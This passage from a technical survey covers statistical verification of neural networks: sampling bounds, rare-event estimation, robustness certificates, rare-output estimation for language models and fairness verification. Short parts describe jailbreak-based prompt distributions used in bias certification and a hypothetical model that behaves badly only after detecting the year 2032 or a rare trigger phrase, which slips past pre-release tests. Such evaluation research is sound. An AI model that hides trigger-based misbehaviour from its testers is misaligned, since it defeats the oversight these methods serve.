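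*CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates controllers trained by reinforcement learning, uses this interval because the simpler Wald interval fails when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The Wald interval extends about two estimated standard errors on each side of k/n. If a sample contains no violations, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 even after only ten draws.

If the violation probability is p, n independent draws contain no violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% confidence upper bound for a sample without violations, which is about 3/n because ln 20 ≈ 3. The table shows how many violation-free draws other bounds require.

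| Upper bound on the violation probability | Draws for 95% confidence | Draws for 99.999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 11,508 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 11.5 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 11.5 billion |

A claim based on random samples gives an upper bound on the violation probability and a confidence, which is the probability that sampling produces a correct bound. Cutting the chance of a false bound from 5% to 0.001% requires less than four times as many samples, whereas lowering the bound by a factor of a thousand requires a thousand times as many. A claim made with 99.999% confidence can therefore still allow a violation probability of one in a thousand.

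Estimating a small probability accurately takes even more draws than bounding it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the usual rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% requires about 10ʳ⁺² draws, over 30 times as many as the 3/n rule requires. All these figures assume independent draws, and a thousand consecutive frames from one camera provide much less information than a thousand independent draws. When the draws are independent, counting violations is also a good check on other methods, as when StarV's sampling test conflicted with its exact mode.

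### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues estimated small probabilities with adaptive multilevel splitting, which builds on a method from 1951. It needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to a violation and reaches zero when the violation occurs. For a classifier, the score can be the highest output among the wrong classes minus the output of the right class. The algorithm has five steps:

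1. Draw N inputs from the distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the inputs reach, and record the fraction 0.1.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy M times by small random steps. A rule called Metropolis-Hastings accepts or rejects each step, so that the copies spread out over the part of the distribution above the level.
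5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero. The last fraction is the share of inputs that violate the property, and the product of all the fractions is the estimate.

A violation probability of 3 in a million takes six rounds, because it equals 0.1⁵ × 0.3. If the network has no violations, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the product falls below a chosen minimum, and return an estimate of zero.

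The splitting experiments used 10,000 inputs and 1,000 moves per input, so each round took up to ten million runs of the network. At a probability of 3 in a million, this saves nothing over plain sampling, which needs about 33 million draws for an error of 10%. But each further tenfold drop in the probability adds only one round to splitting, while it multiplies the number of draws in plain sampling by ten. At one in ten billion, splitting takes about 100 million runs and plain sampling takes a trillion.

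The main test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network had violations and the other 328 had none. Splitting found violations of all 172 and estimated a probability of zero for the rest. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no violations of the eight properties where they were rarest, and it took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting. On an image classifier with two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain sampling wherever violations were common enough to compare the two.

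The guarantees are weaker than these results suggest. A positive estimate proves that violations exist, because the algorithm has found one, but it has no confidence interval. The estimate is correct on average if the moves in step 4 sample perfectly and the score has a continuous distribution. In practice the moves are imperfect, and Webb and colleagues observed some bias when they kept more than a tenth of the inputs in each round. Their estimates varied very little over 30 runs, but all the runs could share the same error, such as missing a small patch of violations surrounded by inputs with low scores.

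The continuity condition can also fail. If the example network's inputs have mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the score is y − 1, both units are off for 95.5% of inputs, which all score exactly −1. The top tenth of scores then starts at −1. Every input reaches that level, so the recorded fraction is 1, and the algorithm would repeat this round forever. A score based on the units' incoming sums would avoid the problem.

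*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports that other rare-event methods often become unstable or fail when there are many inputs or several failure regions. Its baselines include subset simulation, a close relative of splitting. Its method samples from a different distribution, under which violations are common, and reweights the results. Webb and colleagues had rejected this approach because it usually scales badly with the number of inputs. The new method restricts the sampling distribution so that the variance of the estimate stays finite. Finite variance ensures that the error shrinks as the sample grows, but it doesn't bound the error of a given run.

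### Sequential tests against a threshold

An engineer often needs to know only whether the violation probability is below some threshold. If it is far from the threshold, a small sample is enough. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) uses this in a tool called PROVERO. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. If the violation probability is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If it is above θ + η, PROVERO returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. Between the two, either answer is allowed.

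PROVERO runs a series of tests, each of which distinguishes a probability below one value from a probability above another. The first tests use values that are far apart, so they need few samples. If they are inconclusive, PROVERO halves the gap and tests again, alternating between the two sides of the threshold. It divides δ by the largest possible number of tests, so the total chance of error is at most δ. VeriFair, a fairness verifier, also decides how many samples to draw as it runs.

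With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, Baluta and colleagues compare PROVERO against a fixed sample size of 55 million. PROVERO needs only 4,246 samples if the true probability is 0.3.

The experiments covered 33 MNIST classifiers and five ImageNet classifiers, the latter with 15 to 50 million units. For the MNIST networks, with a threshold θ of 0.0001 and a tolerance η of 0.001, PROVERO needed 80,424 draws on average, 687 times fewer than the fixed sample size. But because the tolerance is ten times the threshold, a "yes" shows only that the probability of a violation is at most 0.11%. About 4,200 violation-free draws would prove the same bound with 99% confidence. PROVERO needs more because it also guarantees a "yes" when violations occur but are rarer than the threshold. Much of the 687-fold reduction comes from comparing PROVERO with a fixed sample size that is larger than necessary for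 small probabilities.

On the five ImageNet networks, PROVERO returned an answer in more than 98% of cases, within about half an hour each. The yes/no verifier ERAN timed out on all five. For VGG16, PROVERO needed about 660,000 draws per image with θ and η both set to 0.001. Each draw took about 0.003 seconds, so the three billion draws needed for a bound of one in a billion would take more than 100 days for a single image.

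### A certificate for image transformations

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, claim much lower bounds from far fewer draws. They study random rotations, shifts, blurring and changes in brightness or contrast. Let Z be the largest change that a transformation causes in any class probability, and let d be half the gap between the two highest class probabilities for the original image. If Z is less than d, the network's answer can't change. For any positive t, the Chernoff-Cramér inequality then gives

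P(answer changes) ≤ P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td)

CC-Cert estimates the average on the right from 200 random transformations and picks the t that gives the lowest bound. It does this 30 times, for a total of 6,000 draws per image, and divides the largest bound by 0.9 as a safety margin.

For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, 64.6% of the test images received a bound below one in ten billion. The network classified 73.4% of the images correctly at all 20 angles in a grid. But with 6,000 draws and no change of answer, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a bound of only 0.05% at 95% confidence. Pautov and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of the distribution of Z, since Clopper-Pearson uses only the number of errors.

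The extra information comes largely from the theorem's assumption that the standard deviation of exp(tZ) is about as large as its mean. Suppose a classifier fails for one brightness setting in 10,000 and its output doesn't change for the others. With probability 55%, all 6,000 draws miss the failure. Every sampled Z is then zero, and the bound can be far below one in ten billion even though the true probability is one in 10,000. The assumption is wrong in this example, because the standard deviation of exp(tZ) is about 100 times the mean when t is large, but nobody could detect this from a sample that contains no failures.

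There is a hint of this in the published results. For one MNIST network under combined scaling and brightness changes, 13.4% of the images had a bound below one in ten billion, but only 13.0% were classified correctly at every point on the test grid. If both figures refer to the same 500 images, at least two images with such a bound failed on the grid. Failures that a coarse grid can find are unlikely to be rarer than one in ten billion.

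*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) applies CC-Cert to compressed networks and describes the result as a high-confidence guarantee. That description is correct only if the assumption about exp(tZ) holds for those networks.

### The smallest margin in a sample

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, make no assumption about the tail. They draw N noisy copies of an input and compute the margin by which the right class beats a chosen rival. If the smallest margin is not negative, they certify that the rival wins with probability at most ε. The certificate holds with confidence 1 − δ if

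N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1)

The formula comes from scenario optimization, which requires a condition to hold in every sampled case instead of requiring it to hold with a given probability. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires 25,026 draws. But a nonnegative smallest margin means that the sample contains no violations, and according to the table above, 11,508 draws are enough for the same conclusion. The formula also covers problems with many adjustable parameters, while this problem has only one.

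On MNIST networks with ReLU units and uniform noise, the certified radius was between about 7 and 44 times as large as PROVEN's. PROVEN's radius was much closer on linear classifiers, where its linear bounds are exact, which again suggests that those bounds are its main weakness. However, the two guarantees are of different kinds, because PROVEN's bounded-noise certificate has no sampling error.

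A companion paper, *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020), also estimates where the outputs lie. It fits an ellipse or another simple shape around the sampled outputs, and each adjustable parameter of the shape adds 2/ε to the required number of draws. In one example, 291 draws were enough for a shape that contains at least 90% of outputs. The paper also shows that the smallest shape isn't always the most useful. For a two-input ReLU network whose outputs are always safe, the smallest disc around the outputs extended into the unsafe region, but a larger disc in a better position proved that the outputs are safe with high probability.

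### Adjusting the requirement to fit the network

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that checks whether a network's output stays in a safe set with a required probability. If it doesn't, the toolbox calculates how far to enlarge the set. It measures how far each sampled output lies outside the set, with negative values for outputs inside, and then uses one of two rules to choose the enlargement.

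The first rule, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, bounds the error of the whole sampled distribution at once. It requires 3,800,452 draws for an error of 0.001 at 99.9% confidence. The second rule, scenario optimization, requires 12,510 draws for a satisfaction probability of 99.9% at the same confidence. Scenario optimization enlarges the set just enough to include every sampled output, so one extreme draw can make the set very large.

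The difference matters in the test with TaxiNet, a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline, with random noise in every pixel. It had to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres with probability at least 90%, but it failed this requirement. DKW gave an enlarged limit of 1.9 metres from 381 simulated runs, and scenario optimization gave 2.25 metres from 126 runs.

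The smaller limit has a weaker guarantee. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues chose it so that 90% of the sampled positions were inside, but the DKW error in this test was 10 percentage points, so the true probability of being inside could be as low as 80%. The 2.25-metre limit does guarantee 90%, with 99.9% confidence. Because only one limit is adjusted, 66 runs would have been enough for that guarantee, instead of 381, which take two hours.

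### Probabilistic robustness in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work, including the guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), uses "probabilistic robustness" to mean the probability that a network's answer stays the same under random changes to an input. Some researchers now train networks to raise this probability. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents such training as a compromise between ordinary training, which can leave a network brittle, and training against worst-case changes, which can make it too conservative.

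Studies of this training used different tests and rarely compared their networks with ones trained against attacks, so it was hard to tell how well the training works. *PRBench* (2025) is the first benchmark to compare both kinds of training on the same tests, which measure accuracy on clean inputs and robustness to random and worst-case changes.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) criticizes existing measures for assuming a known noise distribution, which engineers rarely have. Its method learns an unfavourable distribution and measures robustness under it. The resulting estimate is more conservative than one based on a convenient distribution, but it still depends on which distributions the learning procedure can represent.

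The statistical methods have changed less than their applications. *CORE-RL* still uses the binomial interval from 1934, and every later method that avoids the 3/n rule either assumes something about the network or needs access to more than its yes/no results.

### Sampling compared with sound methods

Sampling works for any network we can run and any distribution we can draw from. For moderately rare violations, it is also much faster than a proof. The exact violation rate of ACAS Xu network 4-9 for property 2 is 0.15%. After an hour, PV had narrowed the rate to between 0.08% and 0.29%. A uniform sample of 100,000 inputs would contain about 150 violations and give a 95% interval from roughly 0.13% to 0.18%. At the speed of StarV's sampling test, drawing and testing this sample would take about two seconds.

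Random sampling cannot rule out violations, because any number of draws can miss a small enough set of violating inputs. Estimating the probability of very rare violations, including rare harmful outputs of language models, also takes impractically many samples. Each estimate applies only to the distribution that was sampled, so a new distribution usually requires a new sample, whereas a proof that a box of inputs contains no violations holds for every distribution on that box.

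### Random noise and attackers

An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so a low violation probability may be weak evidence of security. For example, suppose an attacker can change the answer of a linear classifier with 784 equally weighted pixels by shifting every pixel by half the permitted amount. If the pixels instead receive independent noise with mean zero, bounded by the full permitted amount in either direction, the probability of a changed answer is below 10⁻⁴² by Hoeffding's inequality. No feasible amount of plain sampling would find this weakness, which an attacker who knows the weights would find immediately.

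Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be the wrong one when there is an effective adversary, because the distance to the nearest violating input then matters more than how common such inputs are. Pautov and colleagues leave the gap between random and worst-case transformations to future work.

To defend sampling, Baluta and colleagues used PROVERO to find, for each image, the largest noise radius at which violations stay rare, and compared it with the smallest change that each of two standard attacks needed. The correlation averaged about 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for the other, though for one network it was only 0.39 with the second attack. They conclude that the sampled radius can help compare the robustness of two networks. But each correlation covers 25 images on one network, so it shows which images are easier to attack rather than which of two networks is safer.

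Random noise is the right model when the source of the error doesn't depend on the network's weaknesses. Electronic noise in a camera is an example, and the TaxiNet test is a sensible way to study its effect. Another is quantisation, or rounding sensor readings to a fixed number of digits, although the same reading always gets the same rounding error, so repeated readings of an unchanged scene are not independent draws. Quantising the weights, by contrast, changes the network itself. For that problem, *SimCert* (2026) certifies how closely a compressed network matches the original.

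Random sampling from a fixed distribution is the wrong model for the inputs to a malware filter or a face-recognition lock, because people can look for inputs that fool it. Even an attacker who only guesses at random can try many times. If each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a million independent guesses have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A planning program that searches for inputs with high scores can cause the same problem even when nobody is attacking the network, because it may find inputs that the network mistakenly scores too highly.

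Randomized smoothing does turn random samples into protection against attackers. Suppose the network assigns a class to noisy copies of an input with probability at least p, where the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the class keeps its majority for every change smaller than 1.16, whichever direction the attacker chooses. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that p must be a lower confidence bound, such as the Clopper-Pearson one, because a raw estimate can overstate the radius. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an engineer who samples the noisy copies but then deploys the original network has no such protection.

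## Rare outputs of language models under a distribution of prompts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Here a violation is an output that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a poison, and the input distribution is a distribution D over prompts. If M(x) is the output for prompt x, and C returns 1 for forbidden outputs and 0 for all others, the violation probability is

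P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x ~ D

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer one time and a forbidden one the next. The violation probability therefore averages over both random prompts and random outputs. At "temperature 0" the model always picks the most probable token, so only the prompt is random.

### Why the sound methods do not carry over

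Branch and bound halves a box of inputs because nearby inputs tend to give similar outputs. But tokens with adjacent numbers in the vocabulary need not be similar. We could instead put a box around the vectors that the model turns tokens into, but almost no point in the box would correspond to any text. There are also too many prompts to list, since a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows more than 10^154 prompts of 33 tokens.

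Language models are also not piecewise linear. They are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different positions in the text. Attention multiplies activations by each other and applies an exponential function, so StarV has no linear pieces to list. Attention can be bounded linearly, but the bounds loosen from layer to layer as they do in ReLU networks, and language models have billions of parameters. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) also note in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* that these verifiers need the model's weights, which many companies keep secret.

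### Estimating the probability of a single token

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a version of the problem small enough to check by brute force. It estimates the probability that a transformer's next token is a particular target token, using models with one, two and four layers run at temperature 0.

Each of the eight prompt distributions draws the tokens of a prompt independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, another produces English words at their usual frequencies, and a third produces pieces of Python code that end in a colon. The prompts have 21 to 34 tokens and are mostly nonsense.

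For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random prompts and selected up to 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had a budget of about 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The measured probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a 95% interval from 0.25 to 2.4 in a billion.

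Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw prompts from a new distribution q that makes the target token a more likely output, and weight each prompt that produces the target by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution, to correct for the change. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) still draws each token independently, but favours tokens that raise the target's score on average. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through prompts, replacing one token at a time, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

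The other two methods extrapolate from activations and don't need to find a prompt that produces the target. Gaussian Logit Difference fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses it to estimate how often the target has the highest score. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records, for each prompt, the vector of 512 numbers that the model computes just before the final scores. It splits each vector into a part along one direction that matters for the target and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many produce the target.

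Suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme for one prompt in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the target appears for one prompt in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 prompts would almost certainly miss the target but would contain six or seven extreme values of each part, which QLD would combine into about 43 successes. However, QLD only ensures that the parts are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

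### How the four methods scored

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The last column gives the typical factor by which the estimates were wrong, calculated from the second score, the squared error of the logarithm.

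| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | factor of 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | factor of 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | factor of 9 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | factor of 7 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | factor of 5 |

The importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did best. MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. QLD improved with a larger budget but levelled off at a worse score than either, so its independence assumption limits it more than the sample size does.

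These scores make all the methods look better than they would in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, for which the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an engineer with a new model would not have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and needs no such curve. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no prompt that produced those tokens. QLD never had this problem, but it overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

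Parulekar and Liu also adapted the multilevel splitting of Webb and colleagues to language models. Text can't be changed in small steps, so their method changes activation vectors, starting from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to the model's real activations. With a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, QLD beat it, because QLD tends to overestimate. Some of their method's estimates for hexadecimal prompts were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor fit in the tails.

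None of these estimates comes with an error bound, and the experiments cover small models, unnatural prompts and one output token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. C may also be another model that judges a whole answer, which allows for more complex forbidden behaviours, but they did not test this.

### The case for looking inside the model

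Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation methods despite their lower scores. They argue from the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Hilton (2025) made a similar case in the talk *Low probability estimation*, using the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests run before then might never trigger the bad behaviour, but an analysis of the model's internals might reveal it.

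Since 2025, ARC has aimed to estimate properties of a network's outputs more efficiently than random sampling can, according to its own account as summarised in 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 study by Wu and others that achieved this in the simple setting of wide networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs. The study's method approximates the distribution of activations layer by layer, without drawing samples, and can also outperform sampling on rare events. The result may not carry over to real language models, because training gives their weights structure that random weights lack.

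### Forecasting from a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what unwanted behaviour the larger number of queries will produce. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random output for that query shows the unwanted behaviour.

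The violation probability is the average elicitation probability over all queries, so it doesn't show how the risk is spread among them. It is one in 10,000 if every query produces a violation once in 10,000 attempts, and also if one query in 10,000 always produces a violation and the rest never do. In the second case, anyone who finds the right query can cause a violation every time. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast the highest elicitation probabilities.

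They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They then fit a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

For example, suppose the line gives the best query in 100 a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the best in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the best in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the best in 100,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

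The main test of the method covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries about each. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 of these queries, the method forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The method's forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

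Forecasts of how many queries exceed a given elicitation probability were better, typically off by a factor of six or seven. The baseline was off by a factor of at least 2,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes a single run of the model. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

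The forecasts have no confidence intervals, and a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. The method also assumes that risk grows smoothly from the test queries to the rarer ones. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase that occurs once in a million queries, the ten highest scores among a thousand ordinary queries probably contain no sign of it. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, so the errors above don't reflect changes in how users or attackers behave.

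### Certificates for a written-down distribution

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues compute a statistical guarantee instead of extrapolating. Their tool, LLMCert-B, starts with prompts that differ only in a demographic group, such as requests to complete a sentence about a woman or a man in a given profession. It puts the same random prefix before each prompt and runs the model. An automatic detector checks whether the answers differ in a biased way. After 50 random prefixes, the tool computes a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability that the detector finds no bias.

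The prefixes come from one of three distributions:

- Random prefixes are sequences of tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.
- Mixtures start with a well-known jailbreak, a text written to get around a model's safety training. The tool inserts instructions from other jailbreaks at random and replaces a few tokens with random ones.
- Soft prefixes add uniform noise to the vectors that represent the jailbreak, which requires access to the model's internals.

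For the open model Vicuna-7B and 250 sets of prompts about professions, the average interval was 93% to 100% with random prefixes, 90% to 99% with mixtures and 73% to 89% with soft prefixes. The interval for random prefixes is the best that 50 samples can give, because the lower bound is only 93% even when all 50 results are unbiased.

The interval is valid only for the chosen prefixes and for the detector's verdicts, which agreed with human judgement in only 76% of cases for these prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues note that nobody knows the distribution of real jailbreaks, so they had to choose how often to insert instructions and replace tokens, and the certificate depends on those choices.

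The same group has since developed certificates for reading comprehension, tool selection by AI agents and multi-turn conversations. For conversations, the prompt distribution is a graph whose nodes are harmful questions and whose edges connect questions with similar meanings. A random path through the graph gives the questions for one conversation. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into a programming language for describing prompt distributions as graphs and drawing independent samples from them.

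The clearest results in *Lumos* are lower bounds on how often models fail. With 95% confidence, Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. The vision-language model Qwen-VL gives unsafe or incorrect answers at least 90% of the time in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. A few dozen samples are enough to show that failures are this common, but showing that they are very rare takes millions.

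### A sound lower bound for one prompt

Random outputs are easier to analyse exactly than random prompts, because the model computes the probability of each next token. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this to bound the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. It treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that answer, and adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found gives a lower bound on the probability of harm. To find harmful answers quickly, the search follows branches whose activations resemble those of known harmful answers. The bound remains valid even if this guidance is poor, though the search is then less productive.

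In one test, a Llama model with three billion parameters was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained certain keywords. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, plain sampling produced no harmful answers and gave a 95% interval of 0% to 5.2% for the probability of one. The tree search gave a proven lower bound of 4 in ten million.

This rules out a claim that the model never gives such an answer, but a safety case needs an upper bound, and sampling is still the only way to get one here. Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions over prompts to future work. For a finite list of prompts with known probabilities, the average of the prompts' lower bounds, weighted by those probabilities, would already be a sound lower bound on the violation probability.

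## Fairness verification under a population model

In the problems so far, each input either violates the property or does not, and the task is to find the probability of a violation. Some fairness requirements can only be checked by comparing probabilities across groups of people, because no single decision violates them. For example, a lending network can apply one rule to every applicant and still approve women far less often than men.

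### Demographic parity as four probabilities

The requirement that verifiers have studied most is demographic parity. It compares how often two groups receive the favourable decision:

P(yes | disadvantaged) / P(yes | advantaged) ≥ γ

The vertical bar means "given that the person belongs to this group". A common choice for γ is 0.8. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) traces it to the "80% rule", a legal guideline for avoiding discrimination in hiring. If half of the male applicants get an offer, at least 40% of the female applicants must get one.

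The network determines the decision for each combination of attributes, but a group's approval rate also depends on how common each combination is within the group. If a rule approves everyone with an income above $50,000, the ratio of the two groups' approval rates can be 1 in one town and 0.5 in another. Demographic parity is therefore defined only relative to a probability distribution over people's attributes, called a population model.

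We could instead count decisions in a dataset, which amounts to using a population model in which every recorded person is equally likely. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) object in *Fairness as a Program Property* that the records may not represent the population we care about. They also point out that a mortgage program can be fair for one pool of applicants and unfair for another.

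Boetius and colleagues rewrite the ratio using four ordinary probabilities:

- p1 = P(yes and disadvantaged)
- p2 = P(disadvantaged)
- p3 = P(yes and advantaged)
- p4 = P(advantaged)

The requirement becomes (p1 × p4) / (p2 × p3) ≥ γ. Each of the four terms is the probability that an input falls in a particular region, so the earlier methods for bounding a violation probability apply to them. Dividing the product of the lower bounds on p1 and p4 by the product of the upper bounds on p2 and p3 gives a lower bound on the ratio, and swapping the lower and upper bounds gives an upper bound.

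### A hiring program worked by hand

Albarghouthi and colleagues use a small hiring program to illustrate the problem. In its population model, each applicant has three attributes, all drawn from normal distributions. The first is an ethnicity score with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and applicants who score above 10 belong to a protected minority. The second is the rank of the applicant's college, with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, where a lower number is better. The third is years of experience, with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. For members of the minority, the model adds 5 to the college rank.

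The program hires anyone who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5, and it does not read the ethnicity score.

For applicants outside the minority, experience minus rank is normal with mean −15 and standard deviation √(5² + 10²) ≈ 11.2, so it exceeds −5 with probability about 18.6%. The top-five rule adds about 0.02 percentage points. For the minority, the mean is −20 and the probability of being hired is 9.0%.

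| Group | Hired and in the group | In the group | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | p1 = 0.0143 | p2 = 0.1587 | 9.0% |
| Everyone else | p3 = 0.1562 | p4 = 0.8413 | 18.6% |

The ratio is 0.48, far below 0.8. A verifier could reach this verdict without the exact values of p1 and p3. For example, if it showed that p1 is between 0.013 and 0.020 and p3 is between 0.150 and 0.170, the ratio would be between 0.41 and 0.71, also below 0.8.

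The verdict depends on the 5 that the population model adds to the college rank. The same program would pass if the model added 1, which gives a ratio of 0.88, but fail if it added 2, which gives 0.76. Anyone relying on the verdict therefore needs to know the average difference in college rank to within about one place.

Albarghouthi and colleagues repair the program by giving experience five times the weight. Their tool then proves that the ratio is above 0.9, and a hand calculation gives about 0.95. But the repaired program hires 87% of the majority and 82% of the minority, so much of the improvement comes from hiring almost everyone, which few employers could do.

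### How FairSquare finds boxes

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) describes the tool, FairSquare, in full. FairSquare first translates the population model and the decision program into logical formulas. The first formula includes "if ethnicity > 10, then the final rank equals the drawn rank plus 5", and the second includes "hire if and only if rank ≤ 5 or experience − rank > −5". FairSquare joins the two formulas, adds the event of interest, such as "hired and not in the minority", and eliminates every variable that the model does not draw at random. The result is a condition on three random numbers, which defines a region in three-dimensional space.

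The probability of the event is the weighted volume of that region:

P(event) = ∫_region p(e) p(c) p(y) de dc dy

Here e, c and y are the drawn ethnicity score, college rank and experience. The densities multiply because FairSquare requires independent draws. The "if" statements in the population model introduce correlations between attributes and can represent a Bayesian network.

FairSquare fills this region with boxes, whose probabilities are easy to compute. It finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a program that takes logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds numbers that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Here the numbers are the bounds of a box, and the constraint is that every point in the box lies in the region.

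The word "every" makes this constraint hard to solve, so FairSquare first uses quantifier elimination to convert it into an equivalent condition on the box's limits alone. For example, a box lies inside the region x ≥ y ≥ 0 exactly when its lowest y is at least 0 and its lowest x is at least its highest y.

When the solver returns a box, FairSquare adds the box's probability to a running total and forbids later boxes from overlapping it. The total is always a lower bound on the region's probability. The same search outside the region gives an upper bound, so four probabilities require eight running totals. FairSquare stops when the bounds on the ratio are both above or both below the required value.

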